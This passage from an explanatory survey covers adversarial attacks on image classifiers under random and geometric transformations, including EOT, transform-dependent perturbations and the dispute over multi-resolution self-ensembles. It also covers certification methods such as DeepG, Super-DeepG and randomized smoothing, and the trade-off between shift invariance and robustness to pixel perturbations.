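The individual transformation is random, but the average is an ordinary function of the pixels with a gradient that the adversary can estimate. At each step, the attack draws $K$ transformations, computes the gradient through each of them and averages the results:

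$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(\theta, T(x+\delta), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\delta L(\theta, T_k(x+\delta), y).$$

It then takes a PGD step in this direction and draws new transformations for the next step. The parts of the gradient that help at only a few positions largely cancel in the average, while the parts that help at most positions add up.

In the weighted sum, suppose the defence shifts the picture by either zero or one pixel and neighbouring weights have unrelated signs. For about half of the pixels, the two possible weights then have the same sign. An adversary who changes only those pixels moves the sum by about $392\,\varepsilon m$ whichever shift the defence chooses, which is half as much as without the defence. With many possible shifts and unrelated weights, the effect would be much smaller. Real networks are easier to attack than this because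 they have to recognise the same object under every transformation, so their responses must have a lot in common.

An adversary can estimate the average over all 12,528 combinations from a sample, and so doesn't need to attack every one, which Xie and colleagues considered computationally impossible. In their own experiments, optimising for only 21 combinations had already reduced accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 97% to 63%.

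*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) used EOT to defeat the early randomised defences. EOT alone was enough against Guo and colleagues' cropping. Total variance minimisation and quilting lack a usable gradient, so the attack on them also substitutes a simpler, differentiable function when it computes the gradient, while still applying the real transformation when it computes the network's output. The simplest substitute returns the picture unchanged, which is often close enough because a useful defence must leave the picture looking much the same.

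Later defences have had similar problems. In *DRIFT* (2025), adapted attacks reduced the accuracy of two ImageNet networks to below 10% when they were defended by JPEG compression or by BaRT, which applies random transformations. The paper reports more than 50% for its own defence, which passes the image through filters, but earlier defences with similar claims have often failed when other researchers attacked them.

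An adversary without access to the gradient can also average out the randomness by submitting the same image several times. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that such an attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomised defence. Attackers now use random transformations too. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) averages the loss over random resizing and cropping so that the perturbation works however the target system prepares its images.

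### Which perturbations survive augmentation

An adversary can use EOT to make a perturbation survive random transformations, but many perturbations survive without it. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a network with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. They then ran ordinary PGD with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, targeting a randomly chosen wrong label, and applied the same kinds of random change to the finished adversarial examples. The network still gave the adversary's label for 95.1% of them and the true label for 4.5%.

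Another set of adversarial examples fooled the attacked network but not other networks trained in the same way from different random starting points. After the random transformations, only 3.9% of these examples kept the adversary's label, and 85.7% reverted to the true one.

Crawford and colleagues attribute the difference to what the perturbations exploit. Networks learn some patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones, and training with random crops and rotations favours patterns that remain recognisable after these changes. PGD mostly adds or removes such patterns, so its perturbations survive. Perturbations that fool only one network exploit what Crawford and colleagues call bugs, which are irregularities in that network's decision boundary that have little to do with the data. The division isn't strict, and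 many perturbations probably exploit both.

The original argument for random transformations is correct for bugs but mostly wrong for ordinary PGD perturbations, at least at this budget. The exact position of a perturbation matters little if the perturbation contains a pattern that the network has learned to recognise in many places.

This seems to contradict the results of Xie and colleagues, whose defence restored the correct label for nearly all pictures attacked with DeepFool. The difference between the attacks probably explains much of the discrepancy. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which typically leaves the picture just beyond the decision boundary, where almost any change can push it back. PGD keeps raising the loss within its budget and can move the picture much farther into the wrong class. Crawford and colleagues also found that bugs make up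 a larger share of adversarial examples when the budget is small. Xie and colleagues' FGSM results fit this pattern, since larger perturbations survived the transformations more often.

The 95% figure applies to transformations used to train the network. Stronger or new ones might remove more perturbations but would probably also reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

### Perturbations that depend on the transformation

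An adversary can even use the transformation to choose the wrong label. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, computed single perturbations that produce different labels when the picture is at different scales. Instead of one wrong label for all transformations, they assigned a label $y_i^*$ to each setting $\theta_i$ of the transformation and minimised the total loss:

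$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i L\big(f(T(x + \delta; \theta_i)),\, y_i^*\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The expectation covers small variations around each setting, so the attack does not need an exact scale.

An adversary can influence a picture's label separately at two sizes because shrinking the picture discards some of its information. Suppose a program halves a picture's width by averaging pairs of neighbouring pixels, and the adversary changes the two pixels in a pair by $a$ and $b$. Their average changes by $(a + b)/2$, so raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount affects only the full-size picture. The adversary can use the averages to control the label of the small picture and the differences to adjust the label of the large one.

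Tan and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 pictures with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and three randomly chosen labels per picture. For ResNet-50, the perturbation produced the intended label in 87% of cases at around half size, 99% at around full size and nearly 100% at around one and a half times full size. Of the eight networks tested, a vision transformer had the lowest average success rate, at 66%. The attack also worked with blurring, brightness changes and JPEG compression.

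The adversary can assign the true label to the original size, so that the classifier labels the picture correctly until a system resizes it. A transformation meant to remove the perturbation could then cause the misclassification. For small random changes of scale, the adversary can choose one wrong label for the whole range. The ResNet-50 result at around full size covers scales from 0.9 to 1.1. This range includes nearly all of the enlargement that Xie and colleagues used, but the result does not cover their random padding.

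### Multi-resolution self-ensembles

The defences of 2017 added random transformations to existing networks. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) instead trained a network to process several transformed copies of a picture at once, an approach partly inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye. For CIFAR pictures, they made copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and scaled them all to the same size. Each copy got random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels and small changes in contrast and colour. The network received the copies as a single input with 12 colour channels instead of three.

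The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier on the output of each layer and found that an attack on the final label hardly affected the predictions of earlier layers. When an attack makes the whole network label a picture of a dog "car", most layers still detect a dog. The defence therefore combines the layers' predictions into a "self-ensemble".

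With simple averaging, one layer's extreme score could determine the result. To prevent this, CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across layers from all of that class's scores. It then takes the third-highest score for each class, so a class needs high scores from several layers to be chosen.

They tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a combination of three self-ensembles reached a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best adversarially trained networks on a public leaderboard had 74% and 43%, so this was a strong result for a defence that used no adversarial training. However, the CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images,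 so its standard error is about four percentage points.

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* an attack that reduced the defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero. They argued that the defence masks its gradients, meaning that changes that would fool the network exist but the gradient is a poor guide to finding them, so standard attacks fail. Their attack averaged over the defence's random transformations, as EOT does, and refined the perturbation over several rounds.

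Fort found a bug in the attack in December 2024. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that each round limited its own changes to 8/255 but measured them from the previous round's result instead of the original picture. The perturbation therefore reached almost 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20, more than 60% of the full brightness range. Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, who co-developed the attack, acknowledged the mistake.

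Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with the budget enforced. He used a stronger version of the defence than the public demonstration that the original attack targeted. He also argued that some successful perturbations changed what people saw in the picture.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues corrected the bug and published new results in February 2025. The table gives the robust accuracy that each side reported, in percent.

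| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024 | 72 | 48 |
| Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2024, budget exceeded | near 0 | near 0 |
| Fort, January 2025, preliminary | – | over 20 |
| Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, February 2025, corrected | 11 | 14 |

Fort was right that the first attack broke the rules, but the corrected attack still reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort's figure for CIFAR-100, "over 20%", may be higher because he tested a different version of the defence or used a weaker attack. Even his figure is probably less than half of the original claim and well below the 43% of the best adversarially trained network. There seems to be no later evaluation of the defence, so the robust accuracy of the stronger version remains uncertain.

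## Proving that a classifier withstands a range of rotations and shifts

Unlike an attack, a certificate rules out every failure within a stated range of transformations. Rotations and translations have only three parameters, which makes a proof easier, but each pixel's value depends on them in a complicated way. Proofs based on linear bounds are certain but have mostly covered small networks. Random voting has produced proofs for ImageNet classifiers, though these hold only with a stated confidence.

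### Why a grid search is not a proof

Engstrom and colleagues tested a grid of angles two degrees apart, and a finer grid would still leave smaller gaps between the tested angles.

Whole-pixel shifts are an exception because there are finitely many of them in a given range. Shifting an image by up to three pixels in each direction produces 49 pictures, so classifying all 49 correctly proves that the classifier withstands these shifts for that image.

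Fractional shifts are harder because interpolation creates pixel values that no whole-pixel shift produces. For example, if a picture has alternating black and white stripes one column wide, shifting it by one pixel gives stripes again, but shifting it by half a pixel averages each black column with a white one and turns the whole picture grey. Testing only whole-pixel shifts would never show how the network labels the grey picture, so a proof needs a bound on what happens between the tested shifts.

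### Enclosing each pixel between two lines

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a method that computes such bounds. An earlier method gave each pixel a lowest and a highest value over the whole range of angles. All pixels depend on the same angle, but this method bounded each one separately, so its intervals also allow combinations of values that no rotation produces. The proof fails if the network misclassifies any of these impossible images.

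DeepG instead bounds each pixel's value by linear functions of the parameters. It splits the range into smaller pieces, because a line fits a curve better over a short distance. For each pixel and each piece, it computes a lower line in three steps and an upper line in the same way.

Balunović and colleagues work through the example of one pixel in a digit rotated by between 0 and 45 degrees. They sample five angles $\varphi$ (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians), at which the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Of the lines that stay at or below all five points, $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$ is the highest on average. It is not yet a valid lower bound, because at 45 degrees it gives 0.36, while the pixel's value is about 0.30.

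The second step bounds how far the line can rise above the true curve. Let $r(\varphi)$ be the pixel's value minus the line. If $r$ never changes faster than a rate $L$, known as a Lipschitz constant, then its value in the middle of an interval limits its value everywhere in it:

$$r(\varphi) \;\geq\; r\Big(\frac{\varphi_1+\varphi_2}{2}\Big) - L\,\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2} \quad \text{for all } \varphi \in [\varphi_1, \varphi_2].$$

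For example, if $L = 2$ and the interval is 0.1 radians wide, $r$ can fall at most 0.1 below its value at the midpoint. DeepG keeps dividing the interval with the worst bound until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. In the example, it finds a maximum violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. The third step lowers the line by the sum of these two numbers, which gives the valid bound $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$.

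DeepG passes the lines for all pixels to DeepPoly, a program that carries linear bounds through the network layer by layer. The proof succeeds for a piece of the range if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. If it succeeds for every piece, no transformation in the range can change the label. If it fails for some piece, the network may still be robust, because the enclosure is larger than the set of real transformed pictures.

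On a small MNIST network, DeepG certified 87.8% of digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, while the interval method certified 7.1%. For translations of up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77% and the interval method certified none. These percentages are based on the digits in a random sample of 100 that the network labelled correctly before any rotation or shift.

Training strongly affects how many pictures DeepG can certify. For the same translations, it certified 12% of digits with standard training, 46.5% with random augmentation and 77% with augmentation plus PGD training. A random attack fooled the augmented network on 4% of digits, so for about half the digits, the attack failed but DeepG could not certify them. PGD training probably helps because the looseness of the enclosure acts like a small pixel perturbation, which the network has been trained to withstand.

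### What Super-DeepG improves

DeepG is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel and subdivides intervals one after another. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaces both steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA released this method, Super-DeepG, in April 2026. They want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

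The first change relies on the fact that the best line must touch at least one sampled point, because otherwise one could raise it slightly and get a tighter bound. Super-DeepG therefore assumes in turn that the line passes through each sample, computes the best slope for that case directly and keeps the best result. The second change divides the range from the start into enough equal parts to guarantee the precision that DeepG reaches by repeated subdivision.

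The table gives results on the first 100 test images of each dataset. Accuracy and certified rates are percentages of all 100 images, and times are in seconds per image.

| Dataset and transformation | Range | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time, DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | ±30° | 98 | 98 | 98 | 211 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, translation | ±1 pixel in each direction | 99 | 98 | 98 | 461 | 1.34 |
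| CIFAR-10, rotation | ±10° | 74 | 65 | 65 | 2,390 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling | ±1% | 79 | 69 | 75 | 248 | 0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation | ±5° | 59 | – | 18 | – | 3.73 |

The largest speed-up, on rotated digits, is more than 500-fold, partly because DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card. Sampling only ten angles per piece further reduced the time for rotated CIFAR-10 pictures to 1.9 seconds without lowering the certified rate.

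Faster programs can also prove more, because they allow a finer split. Both programs certified 86 of the 100 digits with pieces six degrees wide, and 98, every digit that the network labelled correctly, with pieces one degree wide. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead bounds each pixel with several connected line segments, which follow the curve more closely. It certified 91 digits with six-degree pieces but took 28 seconds per image. Splitting more finely was faster and certified more digits.

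*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduces another fast verifier, FGV. It uses looser interval bounds but is fast enough to run during training, so a network can be trained to be easy to certify. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, FGV and Super-DeepG both certified about 63% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, in about a second each. On the PGD-trained network in the table, FGV certified no more than 23% however finely it split the range, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

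All these networks are small by current standards. The CIFAR-10 network has three convolutional layers and labels only about three in four pictures correctly, and the TinyImageNet network has five convolutional layers. The last row of the table is the most relevant to practical use, because the network had no special training for rotations and had to distinguish 200 classes. For a range of only five degrees, Super-DeepG certified fewer than a third of the pictures that this network labelled correctly.

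### Turning votes into a guaranteed radius

Smoothing takes a vote over randomly transformed copies of the picture, as Engstrom and colleagues did, so it doesn't require analysing the inside of the network. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) showed how to derive a guarantee from the vote shares in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*.

Suppose the system draws its random shifts from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the share of votes for the winning label and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. The label then stays the same under any shift shorter than

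$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With a standard deviation of 3 pixels and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is $1.5 \times 2.56$, or about 3.8 pixels. The radius is the straight-line length of the shift. It covers a move of three pixels across and two down (3.6 pixels), but not three across and three down (4.2 pixels).

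The formula describes the worst arrangement of labels that fits the vote shares. Suppose the network is correct for every shift up to 3.84 pixels to the right and wrong beyond that. It then classifies 90% of the random shifts correctly. If an adversary moves the picture 2 pixels to the right, the random shifts centre on the new position, and the correct share falls to 73%. It reaches 50% at 3.84 pixels, where the winner changes. No other arrangement with the same vote shares fails at a smaller shift.

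The system can only estimate the shares from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 randomly shifted copies of an image receive the same label, a standard statistical bound puts that label's true share above about 0.88 with 99% confidence. This reduces the radius to about 3.5 pixels. If the estimated shares are too close to guarantee any radius, the system abstains.

### When two movements do not add up

The formula assumes that transformations compose exactly. When the adversary shifts a picture by $\gamma$ and the system shifts it again by $\beta$, the result must be the same as a single shift by $\beta + \gamma$. Circular shifts by whole pixels satisfy this condition.

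*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) also treats whole-pixel shifts as composing exactly when reflection padding fills the gap with a mirror image of nearby pixels. This seems too generous, because the pixels that leave the frame are lost. Shifting the row 1 2 3 4 one step to the right gives 2 1 2 3, and shifting it back gives 1 2 3 2. One can avoid the problem for whole-pixel shifts by testing them all.

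Interpolation breaks the assumption even when nothing leaves the frame. Two half-pixel shifts turn the striped picture grey, whereas a single one-pixel shift leaves the stripes intact. Rotation has the same problem at almost every angle. Li and colleagues point out that rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees.

Fischer and colleagues correct for this by bounding the difference between the two results,

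$$\big\| T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) - T_{\beta+\gamma}(x) \big\|_2 \leq E,$$

where $T$ includes the interpolation. They then make the classifier robust to every pixel perturbation with an L2 norm of up to $E$, so that the interpolation error cannot change a vote. For this they use smoothing a second time, by adding random noise to many copies of each rotated picture and taking a vote among them.

The two layers of voting take a lot of computation. With 50 random rotations and 15,000 noisy copies of each, one CIFAR-10 picture requires 750,000 classifications, and the procedure took about 90 seconds. Using 200 rotations took almost six minutes but raised the certified rate for rotations of up to 30 degrees from 19% to 25%.

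The table gives Fischer and colleagues' results as percentages of test images, with 50 rotations for the two ImageNet rows and 200 for the others. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into ten classes.

| Dataset | Accuracy without smoothing | Certified, 0° | Certified, 10° | Certified, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98 | 89 | 88 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56 | 32 | 30 | 25 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 78 | 64 | 62 | 50 |
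| ImageNet | 38 | 16 | 12 | 6 |

Most of the loss occurs before any rotation, because the classifier has to tolerate the added noise. The ImageNet rows also use a weaker bound. Computing the largest interpolation error over all angles took too long for large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among ten random angles. They acknowledge that these certificates therefore formally hold only against randomly chosen rotations.

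Without the correction, smoothing is a much more accurate defence, but its robustness is not proven. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 26% accuracy under the worst of 100 random rotations, and voting raised this to 85%. However, the attack seems to have chosen the rotations that were worst for the network without voting, so an adversary who accounted for the vote might reduce accuracy further.

### Proving the gaps between sampled angles

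Li and colleagues' method, also called TSS, handles rotation by repairing the grid search. It rotates the picture to many sampled angles $\alpha_i$ and uses smoothing with pixel noise to compute how large a perturbation the label can withstand at each one. It then proves that every angle between the samples gives a picture within that distance of a sampled one. The condition is

$$\max_{\alpha}\,\min_i \,\|T_\alpha(x) - T_{\alpha_i}(x)\|_2 < R,$$

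where $R$ is the smallest of the guaranteed distances.

A Lipschitz constant bounds the left-hand side, as in DeepG, but here it limits how fast the whole picture changes with the angle. If the picture changes by at most 2 units of L2 distance per degree and $R$ is 0.5, samples 0.4 degrees apart are enough. Every angle is then within 0.2 degrees of a sample, so every picture is within 0.4 units of a sampled picture, which is less than $R$.

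This approach compares single rotations of the original picture, so it doesn't require two successive rotations to equal one rotation by the combined angle. Its bound on the gaps covers every angle. The method certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees, compared with 6% for Fischer and colleagues. The two studies used differently trained networks, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

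### Rotating and shifting at once

Certifying a classifier against rotations and translations separately does not certify it against combinations of the two, because some images are misclassified only when an adversary applies both.

DeepG can compute bounds for a sequence of transformations at once, but they are looser than the bounds for a single transformation. On CIFAR-10, it certified 87.8% of correctly classified images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and 54.2% for rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with a slight shear. For images of digits under combined scaling, rotation and brightness changes, it certified 34%, although a random attack found no failures.

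The number of pieces also multiplies when transformations are combined. Super-DeepG used 60 pieces for rotations of MNIST digits and 100 for translations, so covering both together with the same split would need 6,000. Cohen and colleagues' method extends to such combinations in principle, but they report results only for single transformations. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) presents a tool that benchmarks large ImageNet networks on rotation, scaling and translation together.

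One might hope to save work by measuring how the network responds to a small rotation and a small shift separately and adding the two responses. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, show that bilinear interpolation can make this wrong even for very small movements. If a pixel has value $x_0$ and its neighbours have values $x_{-1}$ and $x_1$, sampling a distance $t$ away changes the value by

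$$t\,\frac{x_1 - x_{-1}}{2} + |t|\,\frac{x_1 - 2x_0 + x_{-1}}{2}.$$

The second term depends on the size of the movement but not its direction. If a white pixel with the value 1 lies between two black ones, moving the sampling point 0.3 pixels toward either one lowers the value to 0.7. If a rotation moves the point 0.3 pixels to the right and a translation moves it 0.3 pixels to the left, the movements cancel and the value stays 1, but adding the two separate changes would predict 0.4. The error is proportional to the movement, so a smaller movement does not make the prediction relatively more accurate.

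These errors can cancel across the pixels of a picture, so Bounja and Sakat tested whether they affect the label. They searched for harmful combinations of rotations up to 2 degrees and shifts up to one pixel on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. The search found 41 label changes when it added the separate responses to rotation and shift, and 51 when it used a formula that includes their interaction. On ImageNet-style photographs, the formula reduced the error rate for predicting label changes from 12.0% to 10.2%. A simpler method that directly measures the network's response to each combined movement had an error rate of 10.0% but took longer to compute.

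Bounja and Sakat do not claim to certify networks. Their formula ignores larger-scale changes in how the network responds, and they do not bound the resulting error. Their result does explain why DeepG bounds the complete transformation, including interpolation, instead of combining a bound for each part.

### Transformations and pictures outside the proof

A certificate covers only the specific transformations it was computed for, including how they fill the border. DeepG, Super-DeepG and the smoothing method of Fischer and colleagues all use bilinear interpolation. The last two fill missing areas with black, so their translation certificates do not cover crop shifts. A certificate for rotations also does not cover the smooth warps of Xiao and colleagues. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that earlier smoothing methods handle only transformations with a simple mathematical structure, such as translation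 and rotation.

The certified rates also describe test pictures in their original position, but a deployed system may receive a picture that someone has already rotated. This makes no difference for pixel perturbations, because a guarantee for every picture within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the received one also covers the original. But turning a rotated picture back does not restore the original exactly, so a certificate computed around the rotated picture may not cover the original. Fischer and colleagues address this with a version of their method that uses an error bound estimated from training images. It certified that 91 of 100 adversarially rotated digits had the same label as their originals, and all 91 labels were correct.

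Smoothing certificates can also be false by chance. In Fischer and colleagues' experiments, each certificate holds with 99% confidence, so on average up to ten in 1,000 could be wrong. Their error bound may also fail for about 1% of pictures. Cohen and colleagues rule out smoothing for aircraft, which require deterministic guarantees.

Even a deterministic certificate proves only that the model's label stays the same, so that label can differ from the human label if the allowed changes alter what the picture shows.

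## What invariance to shifts and rotations costs in robustness to pixel perturbations

A classifier that gives every shifted version of a picture the same label can't rely on where things are in it. If the patterns it can still use are faint, an adversary can cancel them with a very small pixel perturbation. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens to linear classifiers and some very wide networks, and reports the same tendency in ordinary networks. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports that layers equivariant to rotations and changes of scale instead increase robustness. Both studies mainly concern networks without adversarial training. A network trained on both spatial and pixel attacks can withstand each almost as well as a network specialised for it, but does much worse when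 the adversary combines them.

### Only mean brightness can separate the classes

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and compares the sum, $w \cdot x$, with a threshold $T$. To be invariant to circular shifts, it must give all $d$ shifted versions $x^s$ of a $d$-pixel image sums on the same side of $T$.

Over all the shifts, each pixel value visits every position exactly once. The shifted versions therefore average to a uniform grey image in which every pixel has the mean brightness of the original, $\mu(x)$. The average score is

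$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{s} w \cdot x^s = \mu(x) \sum_i w_i.$$

If every shifted version scores below $T$, the average does too. Every image in one class must therefore have a higher mean brightness than every image in the other. For example, if a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5 contain the same amount of ink, no shift-invariant linear classifier can tell them apart.

The same average limits the margin, the gap between the two classes across the boundary. If the weight vector has length 1, differences in score are distances perpendicular to the boundary. The shifted version closest to the boundary can't be farther from it than the average, so the margin is at most the difference in mean brightness multiplied by $\sum_i w_i$. For a vector of length 1, this sum is largest when all weights equal $1/\sqrt{d}$, which gives $\sqrt{d}$. The best possible margin is therefore

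$$\sqrt{d}\,\Big(\min_{x \in B} \mu(x) - \max_{x \in A} \mu(x)\Big),$$

where $B$ is the brighter class and $A$ the darker one.

### A white dot and a black dot

Singla and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two classes of one image each. One image has a white dot (1) on a grey background (0), and the other has a black dot (−1) in the same place. A linear classifier that need not be invariant can use that pixel alone, which gives a margin of 2 and puts each image at a distance of 1 from the boundary.

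A shift-invariant linear classifier has to use the mean brightness, which is $1/d$ for one image and $-1/d$ for the other. The margin shrinks to $\sqrt{d} \times 2/d = 2/\sqrt{d}$, and the distance to the boundary shrinks to $1/\sqrt{d}$. That distance is 1/28 for a 28 by 28 image and 1/224 for a 224 by 224 image.

The adversary can move the 28 by 28 image of a white dot to the decision boundary by darkening every pixel by 1/784, or about 0.0013. When brightness runs from −1 to 1, an 8-bit image stores it in steps of about 0.0078, so this change is about a sixth of a step.

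A classifier can be invariant to shifts without losing this much robustness. For example, a nonlinear classifier could compare how far the brightest pixel is above grey with how far the darkest is below it. This rule is also exactly invariant to circular shifts, but to reach its boundary, the adversary would have to lower the white dot to 0.5 and darken another pixel to −0.5. That perturbation has an L2 norm of about 0.71, whatever the size of the image. Nearly all of the loss in the example therefore comes from combining invariance with a linear boundary, so the example matters for neural networks only if training leads them to a similar boundary.

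### Why some wide networks learn the same boundary

Singla and colleagues prove that certain networks do learn it. Their proof uses earlier results showing that a network with infinitely many units in a layer behaves in training like a kernel method. Its output for an image $z$ is a weighted sum of the similarities between $z$ and the training images. The similarity function $k$, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the network's design.

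With two training images $x$ and $-x$ that have opposite labels, such as the two dots, the output is proportional to $k(z, x) - k(z, -x)$. For a fully connected network with two layers and ReLU, the kernel is

$$k(z,x) = \frac{1}{\pi}\big(2\,z\cdot x\,(\pi - \varphi) + \|z\|\,\|x\|\sin\varphi\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $z$ and $x$. Replacing $x$ with $-x$ turns the angle into $\pi - \varphi$, which has the same sine. The second term therefore cancels in the subtraction, leaving $2\,z \cdot x$. The boundary is linear, and each dot image lies at a distance of 1 from it.

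A two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling has a kernel that averages this comparison over all pairs of small patches from the two images. The difference is then proportional to the sum of the products of all pairs of patches. With circular padding, each position within a patch runs over the whole image, so the sum simplifies to a multiple of

$$\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

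This boundary is linear too, but it depends only on the mean brightness of $z$, and its distance from the dot images is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

The proof covers only networks with two layers, infinitely many units or filters, and no bias terms (the constants that networks usually add before ReLU). It also assumes exactly two training images, each the negative of the other, and an invertible matrix of similarities between them. For the convolutional network, the invertibility condition rules out images whose values sum to zero.

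The finite networks that Singla and colleagues trained on the dots nevertheless behaved as predicted. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation needed an L2 distance of about 1 to fool the fully connected network, but only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ to fool the convolutional one. The image that fooled the fully connected network was almost plain grey, while the one that fooled the convolutional network looked just like the original.

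### Experiments on ordinary datasets

The most controlled experiment uses MNIST and changes only the padding. Singla and colleagues trained convolutional networks with a single layer of 1,000 filters, each 28 by 28 pixels. Without padding, each filter fits over the image in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Circular padding lets the filters slide to more positions, and the network averages their responses. All the networks have the same number of weights.

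Consistency under random circular shifts was 18% without padding and 22% with 12 pixels of padding, then rose to 38% with 20 pixels, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD attacks under both the L2 and L-infinity norms. Consistency hardly changes over the first 12 pixels, so the evidence for this trade-off comes mainly from the networks with more padding.

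The other experiments compare networks of different designs. The table gives their consistency in percent. In every row, the less consistent networks were more robust to PGD.

| Dataset | Less consistent networks | Consistency | More consistent networks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 16–21 | One-layer convolutional | 100 by design |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse fully connected; AlexNet | 29; 35 | ResNets | over 75 |
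| ImageNet | AlexNet | 78 | Other convolutional networks | over 85 |
| ImageNet, with extra pretraining | Two vision transformers | 78; 84 | Two ResNets | 87; 88 |

AlexNet, an early convolutional network, is more sensitive to shifts because it ends in fully connected layers instead of global pooling. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, fully connected networks were again more robust than ResNets to pixel perturbations, especially large ones, although the ResNets were much more accurate on unperturbed images.

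### Other explanations for the pattern

The comparisons between designs are weak evidence about invariance, because the networks differ in many other ways. AlexNet is much shallower than a ResNet and lacks its shortcut connections between layers. Singla and colleagues checked the effect of batch normalisation, a rescaling of features during training that other researchers had blamed for adversarial vulnerability. VGG networks without it were still much less robust than AlexNet, but other differences could still explain the gap.

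The transformer result is especially hard to attribute to shift invariance. The transformers were much more robust than the ResNets, yet one transformer had a consistency of 84% and one ResNet 87%. Attention and the division into patches could easily have had a larger effect than this three-point difference.

Ordinary accuracy is another possible cause. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the more robust networks were also less accurate on unaltered pictures, and earlier research found that very accurate networks may rely on patterns that are easy to disturb. A network that never learned these patterns would be less accurate and more robust, whether or not it was invariant to shifts. This objection doesn't apply to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, because the fully connected and convolutional networks compared there had about the same ordinary accuracy.

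The attack was also fairly weak. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, PGD took ten steps from a single random starting point. Such an attack can wrongly rank two networks by robustness if one network's loss surface is harder to search. More steps and several restarts would make the comparison more reliable.

Finally, these networks had no adversarial training, and standard networks usually fail completely at the perturbation budgets used to test defences. Rowe and colleagues, for example, measured a robust accuracy of 2% on MNIST and 0% on CIFAR-10 for standard networks under PGD. The loss of robustness from invariance is therefore visible mostly at smaller budgets. The experiments do not show whether making an adversarially trained network less invariant to shifts would also make it more robust.

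The padding experiment avoids comparing different designs, and the dot experiment agrees with a proof, so together they are fairly good evidence that shift invariance can lower robustness in small, undefended networks. It is much less certain how much of the difference in robustness between AlexNet and a ResNet is due to shift invariance.

### When the shift-invariant network is more robust

Singla and colleagues also constructed a case in which the shift-invariant network is more robust. They generated two sets of signals, each in a different way, with 2,000 values per signal, and trained a fully connected network and a shift-invariant convolutional network on each set.

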